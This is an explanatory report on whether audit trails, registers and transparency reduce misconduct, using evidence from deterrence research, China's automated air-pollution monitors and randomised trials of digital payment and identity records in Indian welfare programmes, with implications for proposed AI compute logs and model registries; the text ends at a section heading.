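# Do transparency and audit-trail technologies reduce misconduct, and what follows for AI accountability?

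## What is an audit trail, and how could it reduce misconduct?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish who did what and when. Banks record transfers, for example, and hospitals record who opened which patient's file. These records help people find out how a failure came about. They are also meant to influence behaviour, on the theory that people whose actions leave a trace will steal less, report more honestly and keep to safety rules. Governments and researchers now want to use such records to hold developers of artificial intelligence to account. Most of the evidence on whether that could work comes from older uses of audit trails to monitor officials, hospital staff, truck drivers, polluters and taxpayers.

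### Records, registers and monitoring

A record is any stored information about something that happened, such as a shop receipt. An audit trail also shows the order of events and who was responsible for each. For example, the edit history of a shared document lists every change with its time and the name of the person who made it. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that each entry in a computer's audit trail include the time of the event, the user's identity, the program or command, and the result. An entry showing that a user tried to delete the log itself is much more useful to a reviewer than one showing only that the user gave a delete command.

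A register is an official list in which people or firms must enter required information about themselves or their products. When founders register a company, for example, they name someone who can receive legal papers on its behalf, so that others can sue it. An official can learn from a register who exists and who is responsible, but not much about what they do from day to day.

Public disclosure means publishing information so that anyone can react to it, as when a restaurant has to post its hygiene grade in the window. Live monitoring means that a person or program observes conduct as it happens and can step in, as when a guard watches a shop's camera screens. If nobody is watching and the camera only stores footage, the shop has a record instead. These categories overlap, since some registers are open to the public and others are confidential.

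Misconduct here means theft, such as an official paying wages to invented workers; false reporting, such as a factory understating its emissions; or breaking a safety rule, such as a truck driver driving longer than the law allows. It does not include honest mistakes or conduct that is harmful but legal.

### Three proposals for AI

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out large data centres keep compute logs, which record how much computing power was used, by whom and for which job. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a company would use allocation logs and bills to calculate each customer's total computing use in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and report it twice a year.

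*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers in which developers would have to enter their most capable models before release, with details such as training data, computing power used and test results. New York opened a related register in November 2026, for developers rather than individual models. Fines can reach $1 million for a single violation, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

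*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations that build or use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, keep an audit trail. The trail would link each technical change to the person who approved it, and it would be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration or deletion could be detected. If a bank's chatbot gave a customer unsuitable mortgage advice, investigators could then find out which version was running that day and who had authorised its release.

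### From record to behaviour

NIST gives the example of a personnel office whose clerks may open the staff files they are responsible for. One clerk prints far more of them than the others, perhaps to sell the data. A password cannot stop this, because the clerk is allowed to open the files. An audit trail might, but only if several things happen in sequence.

An audit trail covers only the actions it records, such as printing. A clerk who photographs the screen instead leaves no entry. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, noted that illegal traders prefer cash to cheques because cash leaves no record of the transaction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out a similar limit in AI, where cloud providers' records do not cover computers that a developer owns.

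Someone also has to review the records. In its bulletin, NIST judged that even the best planned audit trail is "of limited value" without timely review. NIST thought it was almost never feasible for people to read a large system's records as they come in, and recommended software that strips out routine entries and flags odd ones.

Whoever looks must also recognise the breach, which takes some knowledge of what normal printing looks like and can be hard even when the evidence is in plain view. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment over the alleged smuggling of AI chips to China, in which the defendants allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find.

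Once an audit trail reveals misconduct, the employer must act on it. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods only detect violations, and that an authority still has to investigate and penalise them. Ojewale and colleagues likewise treat records as support for accountability, which also requires identifiable people, someone with the standing to question them, and possible consequences.

An audit trail can catch a clerk after the fact, but it deters misconduct only if clerks expect to be caught. A secret audit trail can lead to dismissals without deterring anyone, while a widely feared one can deter people for a while even if nobody reads it. NIST asserts in a bulletin that users who know about the logging are less likely to evade the rules, but provides no measurements to support this.

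### The arithmetic of deterrence

Becker, an economist, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it (the value they place on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources differently. In Becker's notation the expected utility of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

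where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money. For someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average sum, this shrinks to Y − p × f. Subtract what the honest course would have brought, call the difference the gain, and the threat deters whenever the gain is smaller than p × f.

Becker's p covers everything between the act and the punishment. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks it up into a chain of conditional probabilities: of apprehension, of prosecution once apprehended, and so on. The same can be done for a record. The threat then deters misconduct when

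gain < c × r × d × q × F

Here c is coverage, the share of relevant conduct that the record captures; r is the review rate, the share of recorded conduct that someone checks; d is the chance that the reviewer recognises a breach; q is the chance that a sanction follows; and F is the size of the sanction. The table starts from invented but not unrealistic values and changes one at a time.

| | c | r | d | q | F | Expected penalty |
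|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million | $45,000 |
| Full coverage | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Perfect recognition | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 | $10 million | $90,000 |
| Ten times the review | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million | $450,000 |
| Ten times the sanction | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100 million | $450,000 |

A firm that stands to gain $100,000 from a breach would commit it in the first three cases but not in the last two. An equal percentage change in any factor has the same effect on the expected penalty, but the review rate has more room to grow. Coverage of 90% can rise by only a ninth, while a review rate of 2% can rise fiftyfold. Because the factors multiply, the expected penalty is zero if nobody ever opens the log, even if it is complete and unforgeable.

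The evidence on crime is against relying on larger fines, as in the last row, even though writing one into law costs far less than hiring reviewers. Becker saw that on these assumptions the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish the few very harshly. But Nagin found far more support for effects of certainty than of severity. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less once they turned 18 and faced the adult courts.

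In Becker's model, offenders who respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity must like risk. Nagin offers another explanation, that getting caught does harm of its own, such as loss of standing among friends and family, whatever a court decides later. Nagin also notes that nearly all the evidence for the effect of certainty concerns the chance of apprehension. That evidence therefore supports raising c, r and d, but has little bearing on q. Apprehension must still lead to some unpleasant consequence. In one randomised trial that Nagin reviews, people paid overdue court fines when they faced imminent and near-certain jail time, even if it was short.

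How far this applies to companies is uncertain. Most of the research concerns street crime, and NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, attributes the weak deterrent effect of severe penalties partly to offenders not knowing what the penalties are. That explanation may not hold for a company with a legal department, which presumably knows the maximum fine.

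The formula leaves out some complications. Deterrence depends on the values people believe, and even a correct belief may not be enough. In a US survey that Nagin cites, young men saw a higher risk of jail for car theft on reaching adulthood, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour. The effective values of r and c can also differ from the averages. A reviewer who picks out suspicious entries checks a larger share of the breaches than of the records as a whole, which raises the effective r above 2%. Wrongdoers can bring the effective c below 90% by moving their misconduct to where no record exists, which is known as displacement. Finally, the main advantage of a stored record over a guard at a screen is that it can be reviewed for as long as someone keeps it, so r can still rise after the act.

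### What a record can do without deterring anyone

Some records prevent misconduct directly, because an action cannot go ahead without the right entry. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that a frontier model is registered before using it, which would leave an unregistered model with few lawful customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that data-centre companies could refuse computing power to developers without a required licence. Someone still has to check the records in both cases, but this happens before the harm and does not rely on deterrence.

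Records also help people correct errors. NIST notes that an administrator with an audit trail can often tell a user's mistake from a software fault, and can rebuild a damaged file from the list of changes. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital group where an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients with abnormal test results start to receive late follow-up. Even if nobody had done anything wrong, the safety office would want to know which version of the assistant was in use and how often doctors accepted its text almost unchanged.

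The last use of an audit trail is as evidence after an incident. NIST compares this to insurance, because an organisation maintains the trail but doesn't use it until something goes wrong. Heim and colleagues expect compute logs to help investigators trace an AI incident to a particular customer. A trail used as evidence must be well protected from tampering, since intruders may edit entries to hide what they did. NIST mentions that a log meant for court might need to be printed and signed every day.

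An organisation can therefore have good reasons to keep a log that hardly anyone reads. It should not expect fewer breaches as a result.

### Randomised trials and natural experiments

Simply comparing offices that keep strict logs with offices that don't is a poor test of whether records reduce misconduct. Some offices may have adopted strict logging because they had a problem with theft, so they could have more theft than other offices even if logging reduced it.

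In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the intervention, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. Researchers can then attribute later differences to the intervention, though some may still be due to chance. Nagin describes a trial in which police patrols roughly doubled at randomly chosen high-crime street locations but did not increase at a comparison group of such locations. Calls to the police about crime fell by between 6% and 13%.

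A natural experiment compares otherwise similar groups separated by a rule, date or accident outside the researchers' control. Denmark provided one in May 2005, when a new law widened the range of suspects whose DNA the police could store. By October, the share of people charged with crimes who ended up in the database had risen from 4% to almost 40%. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before the change with people charged after it. They left out the summer months, when short-staffed police departments were slow to apply the law. Being added to the database cut reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

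The result depends on the assumption that nothing else about the later group affected their reoffending. Anker and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, between offenders whom the reform affected more and less, and found an effect in the same direction. They estimate that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. That is a strong response to a record, but this record had unusual advantages because the police were actively matching it against traces from crime scenes, and a match gave them a name.

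## How can researchers tell whether misconduct fell or was only hidden?

The Danish researchers counted reoffending from official crime records, and the DNA database helped the police to solve more crimes. If people in the database had kept offending as before, recorded reoffending would have risen. It fell, so actual reoffending probably fell by more than the researchers measured.

Most evaluations of audit trails face the same difficulty, and often it is less clear which way the error runs. A new record can change how much misconduct people commit, but it also changes how much of it comes to light:

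reported misconduct = actual misconduct × share that comes to light

Suppose thefts in an office fall from 100 to 80 a year after the employer introduces a log, while the share discovered rises from 10% to 20%. Discovered thefts then rise from 10 to 16, and the log looks like a failure. If staff instead learn to steal in ways the log misses, the share discovered might drop to 5%. Discovered thefts would then fall from 10 to 5, even though staff still committed 100 thefts a year.

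Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, tried to separate changes in detection from changes in corruption under freedom of information laws, which give the public a right to see government documents. After US states replaced a weak law with a strong one, corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled, then declined. They attribute the doubling to better detection and the decline to officials committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts. Convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws do not cover, showed no such pattern, which counts against a general crackdown as the explanation. But the 20% figure assumes that detection stayed at its new level, and convictions would also have declined if officials had become better at hiding what they did.

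Researchers who don't separate misconduct from its exposure can easily mistake a fall in misconduct for a rise, or the reverse. *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (Tavares, 2007) compared democracies on two corruption indices and concluded that corruption rose in countries with new information laws. Such indices usually summarise the opinions of business people and country experts, who may well think worse of a country when a new law leads newspapers to report more scandals.

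### Measuring misconduct by another route

To tell the difference, researchers need to measure misconduct in a way that the new record does not affect. They can ask the people who should have received the money whether they got it, as researchers did in a household survey in the Indian state of Bihar. Such surveys work best when victims know what they were owed, and less well for bribes that benefit both sides.

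Researchers can take physical measurements, which don't depend on anyone's word. In Indonesia, for example, engineers dug samples out of village roads to estimate how much material the builders had actually used. This method is expensive, and many kinds of misconduct leave nothing physical to measure.

A cheaper method is to match two databases. For example, an auditor can compare a payroll with the register of deaths to find wages still being paid in the names of dead employees. This works only if different people keep the two databases, since a clerk who could edit both could make them agree.

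These measures do not have to be perfect. If survey respondents always admit to half the bribes they pay, the survey will understate the level of bribery but still give the right percentage change. The estimate of change becomes unreliable if the error also shifts when the new record is introduced. The best outcome measures are therefore ones that the monitored party can neither edit nor influence, such as satellite readings.

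### China's air-pollution monitors

Chinese cities offer an unusually clear case because researchers could check officials' reports against independent readings. Starting in 2000, the government required 113 cities to report an air pollution index every day. It graded cities on their share of "blue-sky days", which were days with an index below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city got the full 20 points for air quality if blue-sky days made up more than 85% of the year, and no points if they made up less than 30%. The grades mattered for local officials' careers, and the local governments being graded supplied the data.

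On a day when the index was going to come out at 101, officials had a reason to shave off a little. On a day at 140 they had much less reason, since a small change would not have turned it into a blue-sky day. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for the trace that this would leave in ten years of data. True pollution varies with the weather and with thousands of sources, so days just above the cut-off should be about as common as days just below it. They measured the gap as

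θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

where f₊ and f₋ are the densities of days (roughly, how common they are) immediately above and below the cut-off. A clearly negative θ means that days are missing just above the line.

Ghanem and Zhang ran this test on confidential pollutant concentrations rather than the published index. The index converts concentrations at different rates on either side of certain thresholds, which can produce a jump even if nobody has altered the data. For PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, the main test flagged 61 cities, or 55%, compared with about six expected by chance. The researchers found no evidence of manipulation for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. These pollutants seldom prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day, so officials had little to gain from altering those figures.

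They also compared pairs of similar cities, using visibility readings from weather stations whose staff had no stake in the pollution grades. Suspicious patterns were most likely on days with good visibility and little wind, when residents would have struggled to notice that a reported pollution figure was too low.

Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. A city might have closed factories for a few days to get below the cut-off, which is not falsification. Closures could leave many days just below the cut-off, but would be unlikely to produce a sharp break exactly at it, because no city controls its air so precisely. The test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount every day. Researchers can therefore use a gap at the cut-off to detect that something is wrong, but not to measure how far the reports as a whole are from the truth. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A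 Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, later estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

A better test came when the central government automated the monitors. Before then, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without validation. Afterwards, the stations sent them to the central government in real time, and software raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) collected the exact switching dates for 123 cities with 654 stations. They used a regression discontinuity design to compare readings just before and just after each switch, assuming that the air itself would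 not change abruptly that day.

| Measure | Who produced it | Change at automation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PM10 | Local stations | Up 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Reported nitrogen dioxide | Local stations | Up 6% |
| Reported sulphur dioxide | Local stations | No significant change |
| Haze seen from space | NASA satellites | No jump |
| Air quality at US consulates (five cities) | US government | No significant jump |

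When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 rose by an amount equal to 35% of its average level after automation. Satellites, which measure how far particles and gases dim the sunlight, recorded no sudden rise, and they showed the air getting cleaner over the whole period from 2011 to 2016. The reported level rose because the reports became more honest, but anyone with only the official figures would have concluded that the air had suddenly become much worse.

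Greenstone and colleagues considered other explanations for the jump in reported pollution. Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when cleaner air would mask the jump. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the rise was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required readings from at least 20 hours a day instead of 12, but this change alone did not produce the jump. Reported levels were still about a quarter to a third higher over the following year.

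Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. The two teams studied different years, and their tests measure different things. Ghanem and Zhang's test statistic measures how confident researchers can be that some manipulation took place at the cut-off, while the jump at automation measures how much officials had been leaving out in total.

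Automation did not end all tampering. In Xi'an, the authorities arrested five environmental officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). A secure connection to Beijing does not prevent tampering at the sensor, so satellites and nearby stations remain useful as a check even after a government has automated its records.

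### What the reviews of anti-corruption measures found

Few evaluations of anti-corruption measures can check their results against independent evidence such as satellite data. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (Chen and Ganapati, 2018) is a meta-analysis that averages results from 56 studies of government transparency and corruption. Of the studies' 450 estimates, 83% relied on perceived corruption. Only four studies used objective measures, such as money missing from road spending.

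Transparency was associated with less corruption in 349 estimates and with more in 44, while 57 showed no significant association. But the average correlation was only −0.022, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The square of that correlation implies that transparency accounts for about 0.05% of the variation in corruption. Chen and Ganapati interpret the correlation as 2.2% less corruption for a doubling of transparency, but it can't be read that way, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one changes the other.

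The average depends heavily on one study, which carries 42% of the weight because the method favours large samples. Without it, the correlation roughly doubles to −0.048. The measurement problem also affects the average. Chen and Ganapati coded convictions as a measure of corruption, so they counted Cordis and Warren's study as strong evidence that transparency *increases* corruption, although Cordis and Warren concluded nearly the opposite.

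Estimated reductions were somewhat larger in experiments and in studies that covered at least five years. The result for longer studies would be consistent with a disclosure law first exposing old misconduct and only later deterring new misconduct. In the version published in 2023, Chen and Ganapati again report a small overall effect that is weaker on objective measures than on perceptions.

The most recent count of technology studies is in *What works in anti-corruption*, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. It covers studies published from 2021 to 2025. U4 gives the total as 55, but that sum omits four categories, including audits and budget transparency, and U4's own list has 68 studies. Twelve concern technology, mainly online government services and digital payments. U4 classes seven of them as finding significant effects, four as finding effects under limited conditions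 and one as finding none.

None of the twelve studies was a randomised trial. At least four measured corruption with the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by the views of experts and business people. If these people think better of a government because it has put its services online, its score will improve whether or not officials take fewer bribes. One of the seven successes is a system that let public employees report corruption by text message. Its evaluators counted 557 valid complaints, 234 of which involved no financial corruption, but did not measure corruption itself.

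Other studies in the group measure something closer to conduct. One found that Kenyan firms that used mobile money were 3.1 percentage points less likely to pay bribes, perhaps because the payments leave a detailed trail, but it covered only 104 firms. Another used reports from 8,373 firms in 72 countries and found that electronic procurement reduced corruption significantly only where governance was good and international bodies provided support. The one study that found no effect followed computer systems in Ghana's customs service over 35 years. It found that petty corruption was too embedded in working life for the technology to remove.

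Adam and Fazekas (2021) reached a more cautious conclusion than U4's count suggests. Their review, *Are emerging technologies helping win the fight against corruption?*, covered six kinds of technology, including online services, transparency portals, blockchains and AI, and found mixed evidence. Results depended on how well a tool suited local conditions, including people's skills and their support for it. Some tools also created new opportunities for corruption, for example when officials misused a centralised database.

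*Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021) includes only randomised studies, 29 in total. Twenty-five took place in laboratories, typically as games in which players could offer or accept bribes. Control and deterrence, such as audits and fines, reduced corruption. Changes in organisation and culture had no statistically significant effect, though they may need more time than a laboratory session allows. Interventions worked better against embezzlement than against bribery.

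In these studies, a high chance of detection had no effect when fines were low, but high fines could make up for a low chance of detection. This is hard to reconcile with Nagin's finding that certainty matters more than severity. The setting may explain part of the difference, since players caught in a game do not lose a job or their neighbours' respect.

### How much weight each study deserves

Counting verdicts, as U4's table does, gives weak and strong studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effects. It also treats studies as independent, though four studies that use the same perceptions index can all be wrong for the same reason. U4's scoring also favors positive results, because a study that finds a significant benefit adds 2 points while one that finds a harmful effect subtracts only 1. A measure with one study of each kind would score a positive 0.5. U4 itself calls the classification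 imprecise.

A study deserves weight if it makes a fair comparison and measures an outcome that the new record does not distort. Studies that compare perceived corruption across countries usually do neither. Laboratory games do both, because researchers assign players at random and see every bribe, but the games reveal little about officials who have years to find a way round the rules. The Chinese study comes close to doing both for false reporting, but it cannot show that automation made the air cleaner.

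The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials in real workplaces with an independent measure of misconduct. One good trial of this sort should count for more than a dozen correlations with an index of opinions, but such trials are scarce. Mugellini and colleagues searched for studies up to 2018 and found only four randomised field experiments of any kind.

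## Did digital payment and identity records reduce theft from public programmes?

Indian state governments have worked with economists on three unusually large trials of digital records in welfare programmes. Each state introduced the records in randomly chosen areas first, and the economists asked households what they had received. This let them estimate leakage, the public money or goods that a government sends out but that never reach the intended recipients.

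### Bihar: no names, no money

India's rural employment guarantee entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The central government provides the money, and village councils organise the work and pay the wages. Some council officials claimed wages for invented workers and kept the money.

In Bihar, one of India's poorest states, councils used to receive the money in advance. When a council ran out, it asked the block, the next level of government, for more. It had to certify that it had spent the previous instalment, but not name anyone it had paid. The block approved the request and the district released the money, which took three months on average. The council entered the workers' names in a public database only later, and after six months a typical council had accounted for about 60% of its spending. By the time an auditor looked for a listed worker, that person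 might have moved away or forgotten the job.

Under the new process, councils received no advances for wages. An official entered each worker's name and pay in a financial database, which triggered the release of the money without approval from the block or district. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, evaluated the change in 195 blocks with 33 million inhabitants. They randomly chose 69 blocks to use the new process from September 2012, while the other 126 kept the old one.

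The reform could have increased theft, because village officials had fewer superiors to pay off and could keep more of each stolen rupee. Village heads estimated that officials higher up were taking a cut worth 21–30% of the programme's spending.

Spending was 24% lower in the blocks with the new process. That could have meant less theft or less work for villagers, so the researchers surveyed 9,670 households. The official database showed 13% fewer days of work in the new-process blocks, but the survey results suggested a small increase, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 1%. Surveyors also visited a sample of the building projects on the official list and found about 85% of them, with no difference between the two groups of blocks.

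To look for theft more directly, the researchers matched the names of listed workers against a census of 34 million people, and found 5% fewer unmatched names under the new process. Officials also had to declare their wealth in sworn statements. The median official in the new-process blocks declared 10% less in cash, savings, jewellery and other movable property. The average was lower by a similar amount, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

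Officials mainly cut back on the fraud that auditors could now check. The number of workers in the database fell, but the number of days recorded per worker did not. An auditor with an up-to-date list of names can check whether a person exists, but still has to rely on that person's memory for the number of days worked. The review rate r in the deterrence formula was already high, since auditors visited 64% of councils within a year. The reform raised d, the chance that a reviewer recognises a breach. Shortly after the trial, auditors found irregularities in 10% of audits in the blocks using the new process, compared with 5% elsewhere, although there was probably less fraud to find. Sanctions stayed rare, at 1.4 dismissals per 100 audits.

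One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had helped to design the reform as head of Bihar's rural development department, but the spending figures leave little room for judgement because they come straight from the government's payment system. The figures probably understate what the new process can do, since only 60% of the councils assigned to it had used it at all by April 2013. District officials did not make up their losses in the 126 comparison blocks, where spending was no higher than in neighbouring districts.

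The reform made honest workers wait longer for their wages. In the first four months, workers waited about 70 days under the old process and 46 days longer under the new one. Village officials had to travel to the block office to enter the data, and often put it off. Banks let the many small payment requests pile up before processing them.

### How officials ended the trial, and what came later

The savings went to the central government, which funded the programme. Villagers gained little and officials lost income. District officials lobbied the state government to end the reform, and it did so in April 2013, after seven months, according to *Enhancing Local Public Service Delivery through Financial Reform of India's Employment Guarantee*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Spending in the two groups of blocks soon converged again.

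Banerjee and colleagues believe the lobbying worked because only administrative data existed at that point. The data showed lower spending and slower payments, which would also be expected if the programme were collapsing. The researchers did not start their household survey until May.

The central government, however, introduced a similar system across most of India between 2012 and 2015, and in 2015 the responsible ministry cited the Bihar results to the cabinet. Districts adopted the system at different times, which gave Banerjee and colleagues a natural experiment. Spending on wages fell by 19% when a district switched and was still lower several years later. If the researchers allow each district its own trend, the fall is 14%.

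This is important evidence against the worry that officials soon learn to get around any new record. But the researchers had no household survey for the national rollout, so they had to assume that spending fell because of less theft rather than less work, as it had in Bihar. The national system also differed from Bihar's in that officials entered the data only once and wages went directly into workers' accounts.

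### Andhra Pradesh: fingerprints, with a way round them

Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, changed how workers in the same employment programme collected their wages. Before the change, workers were supposed to withdraw the money at a post office, but many gave their passbooks to the local official who ran the worksite, who collected the cash for them. The official could report that a worker had earned 150 rupees instead of the actual 100, give the worker 90 and keep 60.

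The state hired banks to issue smartcards that stored the holder's fingerprints. In each village, a local woman employed through the banks used a card reader to pay out the wages. The holder scanned a randomly chosen finger, and the machine printed a receipt. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) compared 112 randomly chosen subdistricts that got the system early with 45 that got it at least two years later. About 19 million people lived in the area.

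Households in the early subdistricts earned 24% more from the programme, while the government spent about the same. The researchers estimate that leakage fell from 30.7% of spending to 18%, a reduction of 41%. This estimate is uncertain because many households held several job cards, so the researchers had to scale up the official payments by an average of 1.9 cards per household, which also scaled up the noise. If the smartcards had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.11). A comparison per job card, which needs no scaling, also shows a fall and is less likely to be due to chance. Leakage from pensions paid through the same system fell by 47%, although it had been only about 6% to begin with.

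Most of the improvement came from a fall in cases where officials claimed wages in the names of real people but gave them neither work nor money. Such cases made up 26% of job cards with official payments in the comparison areas, and about 8 percentage points less where smartcards were in use. Once these people had to appear in person, officials seem to have given them work. The share of households with work in the programme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%. Budget limits probably stopped officials from recovering their losses through more false claims.

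Collecting wages also took 22 minutes less than the usual 112, and the usual 34-day wait for the money fell by 6 to 10 days. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards benefited from the faster payments as much as cardholders did, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This suggests that the fingerprint check reduced theft, while bringing the cash to the village saved time. The comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial, because cards were not randomly assigned within villages.

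People without a card could still collect their money. The woman with the card reader paid them in cash and ticked them off on a paper list. After two years, only about half of all payments went to cardholders. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this manual override as a loophole, and it may be why the smartcards did not measurably reduce the number of entirely fictitious households. The researchers came to think the override was worth having despite this drawback, because it protected people who could not get a card or whose fingerprints the machine failed to read.

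The system cost the government about $4 million a year for the employment programme in the study area and reduced theft by an estimated $38.5 million. The state still nearly scrapped it in 2013, because local officials kept passing on complaints and rarely passed on praise. The trial's results helped save it, as did a survey in which 90% of workers who had dealt with the new system preferred it.

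### Jharkhand: a record that changed nothing until the state used it

India's food ration system entitles poor households to 5 kg of grain per person each month, for 80–90% less than the market price. They buy it from licensed shops, whose dealers can make money by selling some of the grain on the open market instead. The eastern state of Jharkhand used to send each shop enough grain for all its registered households every month, regardless of how much the shop had handed out the month before.

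In August 2016 the state began giving the shops machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, and recorded each sale. Shops in 87 randomly chosen blocks got the machines first, and those in another 45 blocks waited until April or May 2017. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) compared official deliveries with what a panel of 3,840 households reported receiving.

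The machines alone did not reduce average leakage. In the comparison blocks, about 20% of the value of the grain and other goods did not reach households. The estimate for the blocks with machines was slightly higher, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than 1.7 percentage points. Fingerprints can stop dealers from collecting rations for people who do not exist, but at most 3% of the ration cards were fictitious. Most of the loss came from the 15% of households that got nothing in a given month, and nearly all of these households were real and wanted their food.

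The machines made some people worse off. The machines worked only for customers who had linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, which 23% of households had not done beforehand. These households tended to be poorer and less educated. Their chance of getting nothing in a given month rose by 10 percentage points, because the shops had no effective way to serve them by hand. The researchers estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations because of the machines, although the overall increase in exclusion was only marginally significant. The average household's cost of collecting food, in time and travel, rose by 17%.

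In July 2017 the state started using the records to calculate how much rice and wheat each shop should still have in stock, and deducted this from the next delivery. It counted stock from the day a shop had received its machine, so dealers had to answer for grain they had sold months earlier. For example, if a dealer had received full deliveries for eight months but handed out only 85% of each, the shop would have 120% of a month's supply according to the records, and the state would send it nothing. If the dealer had already sold the surplus, customers would get no grain.

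All the blocks made the switch on the same date, so the researchers estimated its effect by comparing the months that followed with the earlier trend. They could also compare shops that had long records with shops that had short ones.

| | Machines since 2016 | Machines since spring 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stock per shop | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value of rice and wheat delivered, first month | 37% | 19% |
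| Part of that fall borne by households | 34% | 22% |
| Average fall over four months | 17% | 9% |
| Part of that fall borne by households | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of people who got nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Dealers lost a lot of illicit income, but they passed much of the loss on to their customers. The published version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025) estimates that 1.5–2 million people lost their benefits at some point during the two phases. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended the deductions after four months. It brought them back in August 2018, after the household surveys had ended.

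The fingerprint records were also inaccurate. A fingerprint is good evidence that a customer was in the shop, but not of how much grain the customer took home, and households told the surveyors that they had received less than they had signed for. The new rule gave them a reason to sign, because any grain that a shop did not record as sold would reduce its next delivery, leaving less to share out.

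### Would forgiving past theft have helped?

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that most of the harm in the second phase came from holding dealers responsible for old stock. They used the random assignment, which had given some shops about nine more months of records than others, to estimate how the effects grew with the amount of unexplained stock. From this they estimate that in a shop that started with no unexplained stock, leakage would have fallen by 77%, with no reduction in what households received.

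The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors dispute this in an article for Ideas for India (2020). They agree that the fingerprint machines alone brought "pain without gain", as they had concluded from their own survey in 2017, but they call the prediction about a fresh start very speculative. It assumes that the extra months with a machine mattered only because they added to the recorded stock. Dealers could also have used that time to learn how to get round the machine. But the prediction does not extrapolate far beyond the data, since 15% of shops started with less than a tenth of a month's supply on their books.

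Drèze and co-authors also doubt that the deductions reduced theft for long. If the state withholds a delivery and the dealer hands out stored grain instead, measured leakage drops that month, even if the dealer later goes back to stealing. They see the episode as a temporary recovery of past losses, and note that by the fourth month leakage was estimated to be above its earlier trend. Muralidharan and colleagues found that by then the state had granted so many exceptions that it was barely enforcing the rule. Four months of patchy enforcement are too little to settle whether the deductions would have reduced theft permanently. The evidence on harm gives a stronger reason to forgive past theft, because households clearly lost more where dealers had more grain to account for.

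A fresh start would not have solved every problem. Drèze and co-authors describe a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before the deductions, a dealer might have given her rice anyway, since it cost him nothing. Once the deductions began, any rice he gave her without a recorded sale would come out of his next delivery.

The state also treated a missing Aadhaar number as evidence of fraud. It cancelled large numbers of ration cards that had no number attached and announced that it had got rid of fake cards. Muralidharan and colleagues later found that 88% of the cards deleted in the study districts belonged to real households. Drèze and co-authors write that nobody told these families that their cards had been cancelled, or why.

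### What made the difference

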